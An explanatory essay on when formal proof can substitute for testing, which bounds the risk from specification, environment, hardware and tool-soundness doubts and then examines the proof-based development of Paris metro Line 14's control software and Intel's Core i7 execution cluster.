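# When formal proof can legitimately substitute for empirical testing of AI behavior

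## What a proof shows, what a test shows, and what each takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement. An engineer describes the system and the requirement in mathematics, then proves that the requirement follows from the description, nearly always with software that finds or checks the steps of the proof. Testing, which is much more common, means running the system on chosen inputs and observing what it does. The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces it to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct.

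Most engineers who use proof also test. It is harder to say whether proof can ever replace testing for artificial intelligence than for ordinary software, because both methods have serious limits when applied to AI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that testing gives no guarantees and may bear little relation to real deployment. Formal verification gives guarantees, but it scales poorly to large systems and often cannot handle requirements that concern meaning.

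### The form of a verification claim

Every result in formal verification has the form *in every environment that satisfies E, the model M satisfies the specification S*. E is the set of assumptions about the system's inputs and surroundings. M is a mathematical description of the system. S is a precise written statement of what the system must do or must never do.

Three lines of code are enough to show how this works. Suppose they control the beam of a radiation therapy machine, with r the power that the operator requests and X the highest safe power:

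```
read r
if r > X then r := X
emit r
```

Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a routine much like this one in a 1990 Usenet thread, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. Here S is "the program never asks for more power than X". The proof has two cases. If r is greater than X when the second line runs, that line sets r to X. Otherwise, it leaves r alone. Either way, r is at most X at the third line, so S holds. If r is a 64-bit number, it has more than ten billion billion possible values. The proof covers all of them, while a tester who tried a million would have checked almost none.

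Even if the theorem is correct, a patient could still come to harm, because S may be the wrong requirement. Johnson was thinking of the Therac-25, a therapy machine that had killed patients, and he believed that a hard limit on power would have prevented the accidents. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, replied in the same thread that the machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have reduced the dose before it reached the patient was missing. On her account, Johnson's program could have met its specification perfectly during the accidents. Specification fidelity is how well a specification captures what people actually need. Achieving it is a severe problem for neural networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably have no use for a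 network that recognizes dogs. Narrower properties are easier to state, for instance that small changes to an image do not entirely change the label.

E may also be false in practice. The proof above assumes that nothing changes r between the second line and the third, and that no other routine can switch on the beam. A second program running at the same time could make either assumption false, and rereading the three lines would not reveal it.

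The proof also makes assumptions about the machine. Its split into two cases relies on r being either greater than X or at most X, which is true of real numbers. But most processors compute with floating-point numbers, which include a special value called "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether that value is greater than X comes out false, so if r is "not a number", the second line does nothing and the third line sends that value to the beam. To cover this case, a proof needs an accurate hardware semantics, a mathematical account of what the compiled program does on the real machine. Such accounts always leave out some details of the machine. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, recalls the VIPER microprocessor, a verified design from the 1980s. Avra Cohn, who carried out the proof, thought others were overselling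 it and pointed out that it did not reach the lowest level of the design and left out the initialization phase entirely. Even a more complete proof would have treated silicon as a perfectly digital device that never overheats.

Finally, the proof itself may be wrong. A proof tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it was given, but proof tools are programs with bugs, so they may not be sound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that finding an error in a proof does not show how often the system fails. The rate might be very high or very low.

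### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that none of these things goes wrong. The tool is sound, so the theorem is true of M. The world satisfies E, so the theorem applies to it. The machine behaves like M, so the machine meets S. S captures what people need, so the harm does not happen. Harm in operation therefore requires at least one of the four to fail, which gives

P(harm) ≤ P(S misses the need) + P(the world violates E) + P(the machine departs from M) + P(the tool is unsound)

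Mathematicians call this the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. Using the bound here is pessimistic because it counts every broken assumption as a system failure, when many are harmless. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend estimating separately how likely an assumption is to hold and, at the very least, assuming that the system fails whenever it does not. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for writing and judging safety arguments, also has engineers record the doubts about a claim and factor the total significance of those doubts into their confidence in it.

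If the chance of failure is one in a thousand for the specification, one in ten thousand for the environment, one in a hundred thousand for the machine and one in a million for the tool, the total is about 0.0011. Most of that comes from the specification, and a flawless proof tool would lower the total by only a tenth of one percent. Money spent on the tool would be better spent on asking clinicians what the machine is for, so that the specification is more likely to be right.

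The bound also supplies a standard for substitution. A proof may replace a test when people can check the four terms more convincingly than the behavior itself. This standard is strict because tests also check things they weren't written to check. A unit test, which exercises one small piece of a program, also exercises the compiler that translated it and, if it runs on the target machine, the processor. Anyone who replaces the test with a proof about the program text loses that evidence and has to find it elsewhere.

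The standard is comparative, so it doesn't require trustworthy absolute figures for all four terms, which nobody can provide. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI and similarly says that comparative judgments should help with deployment decisions, even if the method never yields an absolute probability that the main safety claim is true.

Proof is attractive where the demands are extreme, because a program that is correct on its assumptions is as correct in its billionth hour as in its first, whereas a system with a nonzero failure rate is more likely to fail the longer it runs. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, develops Bev Littlewood's idea that software may be "possibly perfect" and that one can assign a probability to its being so. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse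 Two-Channel Systems*, apply this idea to a pair of components, one conventional and presumably faulty, the other so simple and so heavily analyzed that a claim of perfection is plausible. Doubt about a specification or a proof tool can stay fixed however long the system runs, but doubt about the environment mostly grows, since more hours of use bring more chances to meet something that E excludes.

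### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails independently and at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If that chance is below 5% for some value of λ, a run of n hours without a failure is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance equals 5% when λ = 2.996/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a run is about 3/n. For example, a thousand hours without a failure support a claim of at most about three failures per thousand hours.

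The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

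Two papers of 1993 made this point in detail. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than the airliner figure. They calculated that a test of one copy would take 1,141,550 years, on average, to produce a single failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

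Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it with evidence. An observer who starts in ignorance and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion. Strong prior belief shortens the wait, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Someone who needs a median of a million hours to the next failure after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million from the start.

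One way engineers have tried to get around these numbers is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment and found that one program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule that out was another long run without failure.

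Redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority output is used, looks more promising, but its benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the voted system fails on about three inputs in a million million. If the versions all fail on the same inputs, it fails on one in a million, no better than a single version. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

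Testing alone can be enough for some systems. The time it takes depends on the number of inputs, so a program that handles one input a month but can be tested ten times a second could meet Butler and Finelli's target after 16 days of testing. A flight control program takes in ten or more inputs every second, so it can't be tested this quickly. Testing alone can also support modest requirements. British nuclear guidance of the period told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 clean trials are enough to support that figure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, although another part of the standard includes the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate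 that way.

This arithmetic assumes that test conditions resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that the test cases must be a statistically fair sample of what the system will meet. They add that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another, and that the same operating system could be reliable at one site and unreliable at the next. Testing therefore has its own environment assumption, which is less visible than E because it lies in the choice of test cases and often nobody writes it down. Testing also depends on a specification, even if only one in the tester's head, because somebody has to decide whether each output is right. But a test on the finished product runs the real program on the real machine, so its result does not depend on assumptions about the hardware semantics or the soundness of a proof tool.

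Passing tests is also weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds forty tons will hold thirty. Programs lack this continuity, so one odd combination of inputs can cause a failure even when thousands of others work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

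### Fetzer's objection

The Fetzer in Paulson's title is James Fetzer, a philosopher who published *Program verification* in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988. He argued that the field rested on confusing algorithms with programs. Deduction can settle what is true of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program, in Fetzer's sense, sits in the memory of a physical machine and makes it do things, and we can learn what physical machines do only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

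Fetzer's main target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science in which pure deduction could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running a program. When the logician Jon Barwise quoted that sentence in his 1989 survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, he left out the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to restore them. Those words refer to the E in the verification claim. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. He thought Fetzer was right about the physical surroundings, but that proof was possible for the mathematical description and useful to the extent that the description matched those surroundings.

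Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter from ten computer scientists, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field had promised absolute certainty about physical machines. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive. By February 1990, in the post that opened the Usenet thread that Johnson and Leveson later argued about, his position was that proofs give "relative, inconclusive evidence" about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had opposed him until then, disagreed with almost none of it.

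The logical point is sound, but it settles less than Fetzer first suggested. It also applies to a theorem about a satellite's orbit, which concerns a model of the solar system, yet engineers still use it to point the antenna. A proof about a model is informative about a machine to the extent that somebody has tested whether the model matches the machine. In the radiation example, the proof reduces an enormous space of possible requests to a few physical questions that an engineer can test separately, such as whether r can ever hold "not a number" and whether the beam delivers the power that the third line requests.

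The link to the machine is often the easier one to check, because many systems share it. A million processors of one design accumulate almost nine billion hours in a year. If their users would notice failures, and if their programs exercise the same instructions, the 3/n rule gives a bound of about one failure in three billion hours, a record that no newly written program could match. Barwise thought the models of computers and programs were "in above average shape" and worried much more about models of the surroundings and the user. He observed that many bugs in released software come from situations and uses that the designers did not foresee, rather than from programming errors. Fetzer had attacked the link to the machine, which is usually one of the smaller terms in the union bound.

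Paulson answers that the objection applies only to people who would give up testing altogether, and the people who build verified systems do not. He asked Gerwin Klein what remains to test in seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of all its functions. The team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct, along with configurations the proof doesn't cover. It also tests the verified code, to confirm that the interface is the one they intended and to measure timing, and it tests the kernel together with the libraries that use it. Most of these tests check S, E or M. None is meant to check whether the verified code meets its specification, since the proof has already shown that.

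Littlewood and Strigini were more optimistic about proof than Fetzer. They thought it might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for software that solves small, well-understood problems, but wrote in 1993 that no problem yet qualified. The best candidates since then are a driverless metro line in Paris, a unit of an Intel processor and Airbus flight software. In all three projects, engineers replaced some tests with proofs.

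## The driverless Paris metro line that dropped unit and integration tests

Line 14 of the Paris metro, also called Météor, opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Computers on board and along the track control how far each train may go, when it must brake and when its doors may open. They also had to keep the driverless trains clear of trains with drivers, which could use the same track. Matra Transport International, now part of Siemens, built the system for RATP, the Paris public transport operator. Matra's engineers wrote the safety-critical software, about a third of the total, using a formal method called B, and ran no unit tests on it.

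RATP had insisted on B because of trouble with an earlier system, SACEM, which controls trains on a busy suburban line. According to Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, tests on site showed unsafe behavior after the validation stage had ended. A few experts then checked the program with hand proofs and found bugs that the test campaigns had missed. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, reports about 20 errors and a one-year delay to the opening. The hand proofs were also very expensive because the experts had to write a formal specification for a program that already existed. For the next system, RATP wanted the proof to be developed alongside the program. It began funding a commercial tool for this, Atelier B, in 1993, and in 1995 it required Matra to use B on Météor.

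### From requirements to Ada

In B, engineers use one mathematical language to describe first what a program must achieve and then, in stages, how it does so. Dollé (2007), an engineer at Siemens, describes the process the company developed from its work on Météor. The process starts with a requirements document in ordinary French, with diagrams and equations where they are clearer than words.

Engineers then translate this document into an abstract model that lists the program's data, the properties that must always hold, and the operations that change the data. Atelier B generates proof obligations from the model. These are small theorems, which the engineers call lemmas, and together they imply that no operation can break a property.

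Engineers then refine the abstract model by replacing its mathematical objects with things a computer can store and execute. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (Badeau and Amelot, 2005) gives an example from a later project, a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. The abstract model contained the set of track sections that trains occupy, and the concrete model replaced this set with an array that had one true-or-false entry per section. A formula linked the two by stating that the set contains exactly the sections whose entry is true. The proof obligations for a refinement require that the abstract operation allow everything the concrete operation does.

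Refinement ends in a concrete model, written in a restricted part of B close to an ordinary programming language. A program translates this model into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work, and nobody edits the result.

Unit tests normally check code against its detailed design. The refinement proofs check this for every input the model allows. They also cover much of what integration tests check, because when one piece of B code uses another, it may rely only on the other's specification, and the tool generates lemmas to show that each use respects that specification.

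### A train in a forbidden zone

Dollé illustrates refinement with a simple requirement, that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions along the track:

train ∩ zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ brake = TRUE

In words, the brake is on exactly when the train and the zone have a position in common. In the concrete model the train covers the whole-number positions from a to b and the zone covers those from c to d, so comparisons can replace the sets:

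```
if c > d                       then brake := FALSE
else if b <= c                 then brake := FALSE
else if a <= c and b >= c      then brake := TRUE
else if a >= c and b <= d      then brake := TRUE
else if a <= c and b >= d      then brake := TRUE
else if a <= d and b >= d      then brake := TRUE
else if a > d                  then brake := FALSE
```

This gives eight lemmas, one for each line and one for the case in which no line applies. The lemma for the first line is easy because if c is greater than d, the zone contains no positions, so the train can't be in it. The third is also easy because when that line applies, position c belongs to both the train and the zone.

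Dollé leaves the second line as an exercise. Its lemma states that if the zone is not empty and b <= c, the train and the zone share no position. This is false as printed, because a train covering positions 10 to 20 and a zone covering 20 to 30 share position 20. In that case the specification requires the brake, but the program leaves it off. Anyone who attempts the proof will get stuck at b = c and discover that the sign should be < instead of <=. The slip is probably a misprint in a magazine article, but it is also a typical programming error. Tests at random positions would seldom catch it, although a careful tester who tried the boundaries would.

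The fourth line has a less obvious problem. If a were greater than b, the train would cover no positions and the specification would require the brake to be off, yet this line could turn it on. The lemma is therefore provable only with the extra assumption that a is at most b. Unless an engineer proves this about the code that computes a and b, it remains an unproved assumption.

The real project was much larger. Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, report 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 lemmas. The translator produced 86,000 lines of Ada from the B. A version of the tool customized for the project proved 92% of the lemmas automatically, and engineers proved the other 2,254 interactively by guiding the tool through the steps. Jean-Raymond Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, estimates that the interactive proofs took 7.1 person-months, based on an average of 15 proofs a day. Abrial invented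 B, so he is not a neutral judge of its costs, but Pelhate, writing for the customer, also thought that software in B cost about as much as software developed and validated conventionally.

### What the remaining tests found

Behm and colleagues write that the proofs made unit and integration tests unnecessary. The team kept functional tests, which compare the finished software with the requirements, and also kept tests on the target computer and on site. By their account, none of these tests found a bug in the proved software.

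Dollé says that Siemens dropped all unit tests but only some integration tests. Pelhate's diagram of development with B still includes tests of the joins between B code and other code. The proofs removed the need to test proved pieces against each other, but not the need to test them against pieces that had no proof.

Behm and his colleagues had built the system they were describing, so later accounts matter. Thierry Lecomte, who works for CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, reports in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that the safety software was still at version 1.0 with no bug detected. Bonvoisin, who ran RATP's reliability and safety division, wrote in 2016 that the software had needed no modification since the line opened. RATP had good reason to look for faults, although it had also paid for the tool.

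*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) is the account closest to an independent check, and it is less favorable. It describes a separate validation that RATP carried out, using deliberately different methods, while Matra was still developing the software. RATP's team built its own models of the safety functions, used them to design tests, and ran more than 5,000 tests on real equipment connected to a simulated railway. The team raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the latest release.

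These figures seem to conflict with the claim that testing found nothing, probably because the sources counted different things. Lecomte's claim is about bugs detected after the proofs were complete, whereas RATP's anomalies were found during development, across three versions of the software. Boulanger and Gallardo don't say how many anomalies were dangerous, or how many arose because the code correctly implemented a faulty requirement. No account reports a place where the final proved code departed from its formal specification. That is good evidence for dropping the unit tests, but it doesn't show that the functional tests were also unnecessary.

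The line's clean service record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all 19 of the original trains had run day and night from 1998 to 2016, their onboard computers would have accumulated about three million hours. By the 3/n rule, that many hours without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per million hours. Dollé gives a figure of less than one dangerous failure per billion hours for the system that Siemens installed on New York's Canarsie Line. A service record would have to be a thousand times longer to support that rate, so confidence at that level has to come from the proof and from checks on its assumptions about the specification, the environment, the machine and the proof tool.

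### Checking the requirements and the surroundings

Behm and colleagues say that comparing the abstract model with the informal requirements is the most important and most complicated validation step. People have to do it because the requirements are written in ordinary French. Refinement reduces how much they must read, since the proofs connect the abstract model to everything below it. On the Canarsie Line, the safety team had to analyze less than half of the B text. Siemens writes its functional tests from the informal document, never the formal one. Otherwise, a mistake in translating the requirements into B could appear in both the program and its tests and go unnoticed.

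This work takes a lot of time. For the Roissy shuttle, Badeau and Amelot report that questions, answers and document analysis took a third of the effort on the abstract model, slightly more than proof did. The Roissy requirements came from an existing shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial says that adapting them caused problems that engineers discovered only while building the model. Metro requirements are still relatively easy to formalize. "No train may pass its stopping target" becomes a comparison between two numbers, and railway engineers already agree on what it means.

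Météor's engineers described the software's environment with what they called basic machines, which are specifications in B that no B program implements. A basic machine states what the proved code may expect from code written by other means, such as input and output routines. The proof assumes these statements are true, so other methods have to establish that the other code behaves as stated. Basic machines put the assumptions in writing, where a tester can find them, but don't make them any safer. B has no direct way to express real-time limits, so Siemens's models also assume that the software runs at constant intervals, which the hardware guarantees.

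Another large assumption in the proofs was that the description of the track had certain properties. Matra kept this description separate from the program so that the same code could run on any stretch of line. To check it, RATP built a tool that used the generated data files to reconstruct the description, then compared the result with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo say that this alone exposed a great many errors. Later systems rely on similar assumptions. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, checked those for the San Juan metro, whose control software Siemens had also proved with B. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that people used to spend more than six months checking some 100,000 items of track data against 1,000 rules. Once engineers have written the rules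 in B's mathematical language, software does the checking in minutes.

### Checking the machine and the proof tool

In place of the evidence that unit tests would have given about the compiler and the processor, Météor had the Vital Coded Processor, a technique from the SACEM project that checks calculations while the train is running. Every safety-critical variable X has two parts, its ordinary value X_F and a control part

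X_C = −(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

A is a large fixed number. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and on the operations that produced it. D changes every cycle, which exposes data that the program has failed to refresh. Adding 2^k · X_F to X_C and taking the remainder after division by A gives the remainder of B_X + D, whatever the value of X_F. A separate tool can therefore compute the correct signatures from the source code before the program runs.

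For example, let A be 97, 2^k be 32 and D be 0. A variable x with value 5 and signature 20 has the control part −63 + 20 = −43, because 32 × 5 = 160 leaves a remainder of 63 when divided by 97. A variable y with value 7 and signature 31 has the control part −30 + 31 = 1. To add them, the computer adds the values, giving 12, and the control parts, giving −42. To check the sum, 32 × 12 leaves a remainder of 93, and 93 − 42 = 51, which is the predicted signature, 20 + 31. If a memory fault changes the 12 to 13, the same check gives 83. If a faulty compiler adds x to itself instead of to y, it gives 40. Neither equals 51, so a fail-safe hardware device puts all the outputs into their restrictive state.

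If A were only 97, about one random error in 97 would go unnoticed. Siemens uses a value of around 10^14. Dollé points out that this allows the company to use ordinary commercial compilers and operating systems, since the protection doesn't depend on their quality. It does depend on the compiler and the signature tool not making matching mistakes, and Dollé argues that they won't because different people developed them independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that kind of argument, but their programmers were all solving the same problem, whereas a compiler and a signature tool perform different tasks.

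The coded processor checks that the machine follows the Ada program, so it cannot detect errors in the translation from B to Ada. Météor therefore had two independent translators. Ouédraogo, Ilik and Straßburger (2023), in *Formally verified source code optimization for safety critical software*, explain how Siemens combines the two protections. One translator's output goes to the compiler and the other's goes to the signature tool, so a disagreement between the translators also produces a wrong signature. Knight and Leveson's warning applies more directly here, because both translators do the same job. That job is at least simple, since the concrete model already resembles a program.

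A smaller project shows how much depended on translation. Lecomte's company used B for a platform-door controller on line 13 and proved all of its roughly 1,000 lemmas. But the industrial computer's safety certificate required engineers to enter the program through a graphical editor, so no qualified translator could generate it. The engineers therefore had to test the code, even though they had the same kind of proof as Météor's.

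Errors could also enter through the proof tool, Atelier B. Engineers could give it extra inference rules when it got stuck, and a false rule might let it prove a false lemma. For example, a rule that concluded b = c from a × b = a × c would fail when a is zero. The Météor team checked the rules it had added and found that some were wrong. For Roissy, Badeau and Amelot list 290 added rules. A separate prover validated 243 of them, engineers validated 27 with some help from software, and the last 20 had to be validated by hand. When RATP automated line 1, it hired CLEARSY to recheck Siemens's work, which included verifying the added rules and rerunning the proofs. Atelier B is not itself formally developed, so it remains in the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not establish.

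### The line since 1998

Météor's control system is no longer in use. Rail Technology Magazine's *Metro line fitted with new automated system in technology overhaul* reports that Siemens won the contracts to replace it in 2018 and that the work took six years and more than 500,000 engineering hours. Trains kept running throughout. Siemens Mobility (2024) announced in June 2024 that the replacement was complete, by which time the line had doubled in length and reached Orly Airport. The company said it aimed to improve capacity, reliability and efficiency, and it does not mention any fault in the old software.

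The replacement, Trainguard MT CBTC, is probably also written in B. In 2007 Dollé wrote that Siemens developed the safety software for all its automatic train pilots with B, and his main example was an earlier installation of the same product. In 2023 Ouédraogo and colleagues described B, the two translators and the coded processor as Siemens's working method. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) presents the modernized line as a success for B but doesn't explicitly say how Siemens wrote the new software. B is still used elsewhere. According to Lecomte and colleagues, Alstom's B-based control system runs on more than 100 metros.

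The approach has not spread far beyond railways. Badeau and Amelot recommend it for procedural, logical software with no floating-point arithmetic, which excludes most neural networks as engineers now run them.

RATP can no longer insist on B, because European procurement rules require open competition and the railway software standard accepts development based entirely on tests. It now asks suppliers for B or a method that can prove as much. Since 2010 it has also carried out its own proofs on software that suppliers developed and validated by other means. Bonvoisin reports that RATP has found unsafe bugs that validation had missed every time it has done this, and early enough to fix them before the system entered service. Replacing validation tests with such proofs cut the validation workload by roughly a quarter. He considered safety-critical software almost mastered by 2016, but thought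 whole railway systems, in which trains, signals, software from several suppliers and operating rules must work together, were far from mastered.

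## Intel's processor unit checked by proof instead of coverage testing

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team at Intel used formal proof to verify the execution cluster of the Core i7, then the company's top processor. The execution cluster is one of the few large blocks that make up a processor core, and it does the calculations, including arithmetic, comparisons and memory addresses. It carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction of a program. Unlike Matra's engineers, who wrote the Météor software in a form they could prove, the people doing the proofs at Intel had little say in the design. Circuit designers wrote it, optimized it until it was often "almost wrong", and kept changing it during the proofs.

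A flaw in the Pentium's division circuit, discovered in 1994, cost Intel a $475 million charge, according to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016). Intel set up a formal verification research group in early 1995. For years it used proofs of arithmetic circuits in addition to a full program of testing, but on the Core i7 the proofs replaced the largest part of the cluster's testing.

### The tests that Intel dropped

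Long before a chip exists, engineers simulate its source code, written in a hardware description language, and compare its behavior with a reference model. They start with easy inputs that exercise basic functions, then try a selection of hard ones. Most of the work is the next step, coverage testing, in which they list every scenario they find interesting and run random inputs, weighted toward those scenarios, until they have hit most of them. They hope the same inputs will also hit most of the scenarios nobody listed.

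For the execution cluster, the team used the easy tests extensively, ran a moderate number of hard ones and did no coverage testing. It temporarily used simulation in areas where proofs were late. Intel also continued to simulate the whole chip, including the execution cluster, and to test the first manufactured chips.

Kaivola and colleagues credit coverage testing with remarkably clean designs, but arithmetic instructions have too many possible inputs to test them all. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of operands, or about 10^48. At its launch speed of 2.66 billion cycles per second, the Core i7 would need about 10^31 years to try them all, testing one pair per cycle. Simulation is far slower, at two or three cycles per second for the whole chip. Before manufacture, a large server farm simulated a total of only a few minutes of the real chip's running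 time.

Some real bugs affect only a tiny fraction of those pairs. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) describes a multiplication bug that appeared only in one rounding mode and only for operands with a particular bit pattern. Random operands would trigger it about once in 5 × 10^20 tries, so a chip doing 1.5 billion random multiplications a second would take about 10,000 years, on average, to hit it. Intel found the bug by formal proof before manufacture. Bentley thought it could easily have survived the tests on finished chips too and led to another recall.

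### Symbolic simulation

The team's main method was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on names instead of numbers. Suppose a circuit should add two one-bit numbers, p and q, and output the last digit of the sum. That digit is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, so the specification is (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The designer has used a different arrangement of gates. An ordinary simulator would need four runs to check it. A symbolic simulator puts the names p and q on the input wires, and each gate produces a formula:

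```
OR gate:         p ∨ q
AND gate:        p ∧ q
inverter:        ¬(p ∧ q)
final AND gate:  (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q)
```

The tool then converts the last formula and the specification into binary decision diagrams and compares them. These diagrams are charts of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, asked in a fixed order with all duplication removed. Two formulas that agree on every input always produce the same diagram. Here the diagrams match, so one run has covered all four cases. If the designer had forgotten the inverter, the last formula would reduce to p ∧ q, and the tool would report that the circuit outputs 0 instead of 1 when p is 1 and q is 0. Two 80-bit operands need 160 names but still only one run, if the diagrams stay small enough.

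An input can also have the value X, which means "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, while one with inputs 1 and X outputs X. Unlike a name such as p, X doesn't make formulas larger, but it loses information. The tool can tell that p ∧ ¬p is always 0, but it computes X ∧ ¬X as X. If a proof succeeds with X on some wire, the result holds whether that wire carries 0 or 1. Engineers therefore put X on everything that should not matter to the microinstruction they are checking, including nearly all of the circuit's starting state.

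Engineers verified most of the Core i7's microinstructions directly in this way. Multiplication was an exception because its diagrams grow exponentially with the length of the operands, so engineers have to cut a multiplier into stages and check each one separately. O'Leary shows how this works for a circuit that computes A × B + C, roughly the way people do long multiplication on paper. One stage breaks B into digits, the next multiplies A by each digit, another adds these partial products with the right shifts, and a final stage adds C. For example, 23 × 14 becomes 23 × 4 = 92 plus 23 × 10 = 230, which is 322. Symbolic simulation checks the later stages against formulas for their outputs, and a theorem prover, a program that checks general mathematical arguments, establishes that the stages together give A × B + C.

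### The theorem and its assumptions

For every microinstruction, and for every port through which it can enter the cluster, the team proved that all possible runs of the circuit satisfy

basic ∧ environment ∧ internal ⇒ result = f(source)

On the right, "source" is the data that arrives with the microinstruction, "result" is what the cluster writes back, and f is the function the microinstruction should compute. The left side lists the assumptions. The basic constraints pick out the case under study, for instance by requiring that the code on the port is the one for addition and that the signal marking a valid operation is on. The environment constraints describe what the rest of the processor does. The internal constraints describe the state of the cluster's own control circuits.

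Defining f for 2,700 microinstructions took much of the effort. Intel's manuals describe the instructions that programmers use, but many auxiliary microinstructions had no precise documentation. The most persistent difficulty was deciding which results could be "don't-cares", where any value is acceptable. A manual might leave a result undefined even though compatibility with earlier chips required a particular value.

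Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, illustrate an environment constraint with a small example. An adder takes one cycle, a multiplier takes two, and both send their results over the same wires. If a multiplication starts in cycle 0 and an addition in cycle 1, the results collide in cycle 2. The adder therefore gives the right answer only if no multiplication started one cycle earlier. In slides on the same work, Kaivola and Bar-Kama (2022) warn against the simpler assumption that no other operation is active at any other time. A proof that relied on this assumption would apply only when the chip performs no other operations.

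The internal constraints concern the circuit itself, so the team could prove them. It used an invariant, a statement that is true when the circuit finishes starting up and, if true in one cycle, is also true in the next. The invariant is therefore true in every cycle from then on. The team then showed that the invariant, together with the basic constraints and further assumptions about the cluster's inputs, implies the internal constraints.

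The invariant had about 800 parts, mostly because of a power-saving technique called clock gating. A circuit whose clock ticks every cycle keeps taking in new values, so anything true of its inputs soon becomes true of its contents. The Core i7 stops the clock in idle circuits, which hold their old values until it starts again. So facts that would otherwise have followed from the environment constraints had to be stated in the invariant. Kaivola and colleagues called it "something of a black art" to find the right statements.

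A result often goes straight from one microinstruction to the next without passing through a register, so the team proved that each microinstruction receives the right data. It also proved that the cluster's internal registers change only when a microinstruction is supposed to change them.

### Turning assumptions into checkers

No proof about the execution cluster could justify the environment constraints, because they describe circuits outside it. The team's software therefore translated each constraint into a checker, a small program that monitors the signals during simulation and reports any cycle in which the constraint is violated. The checkers ran during the whole-chip simulations that Intel was already doing, in which the cluster was connected to the actual designs of the neighboring circuits.

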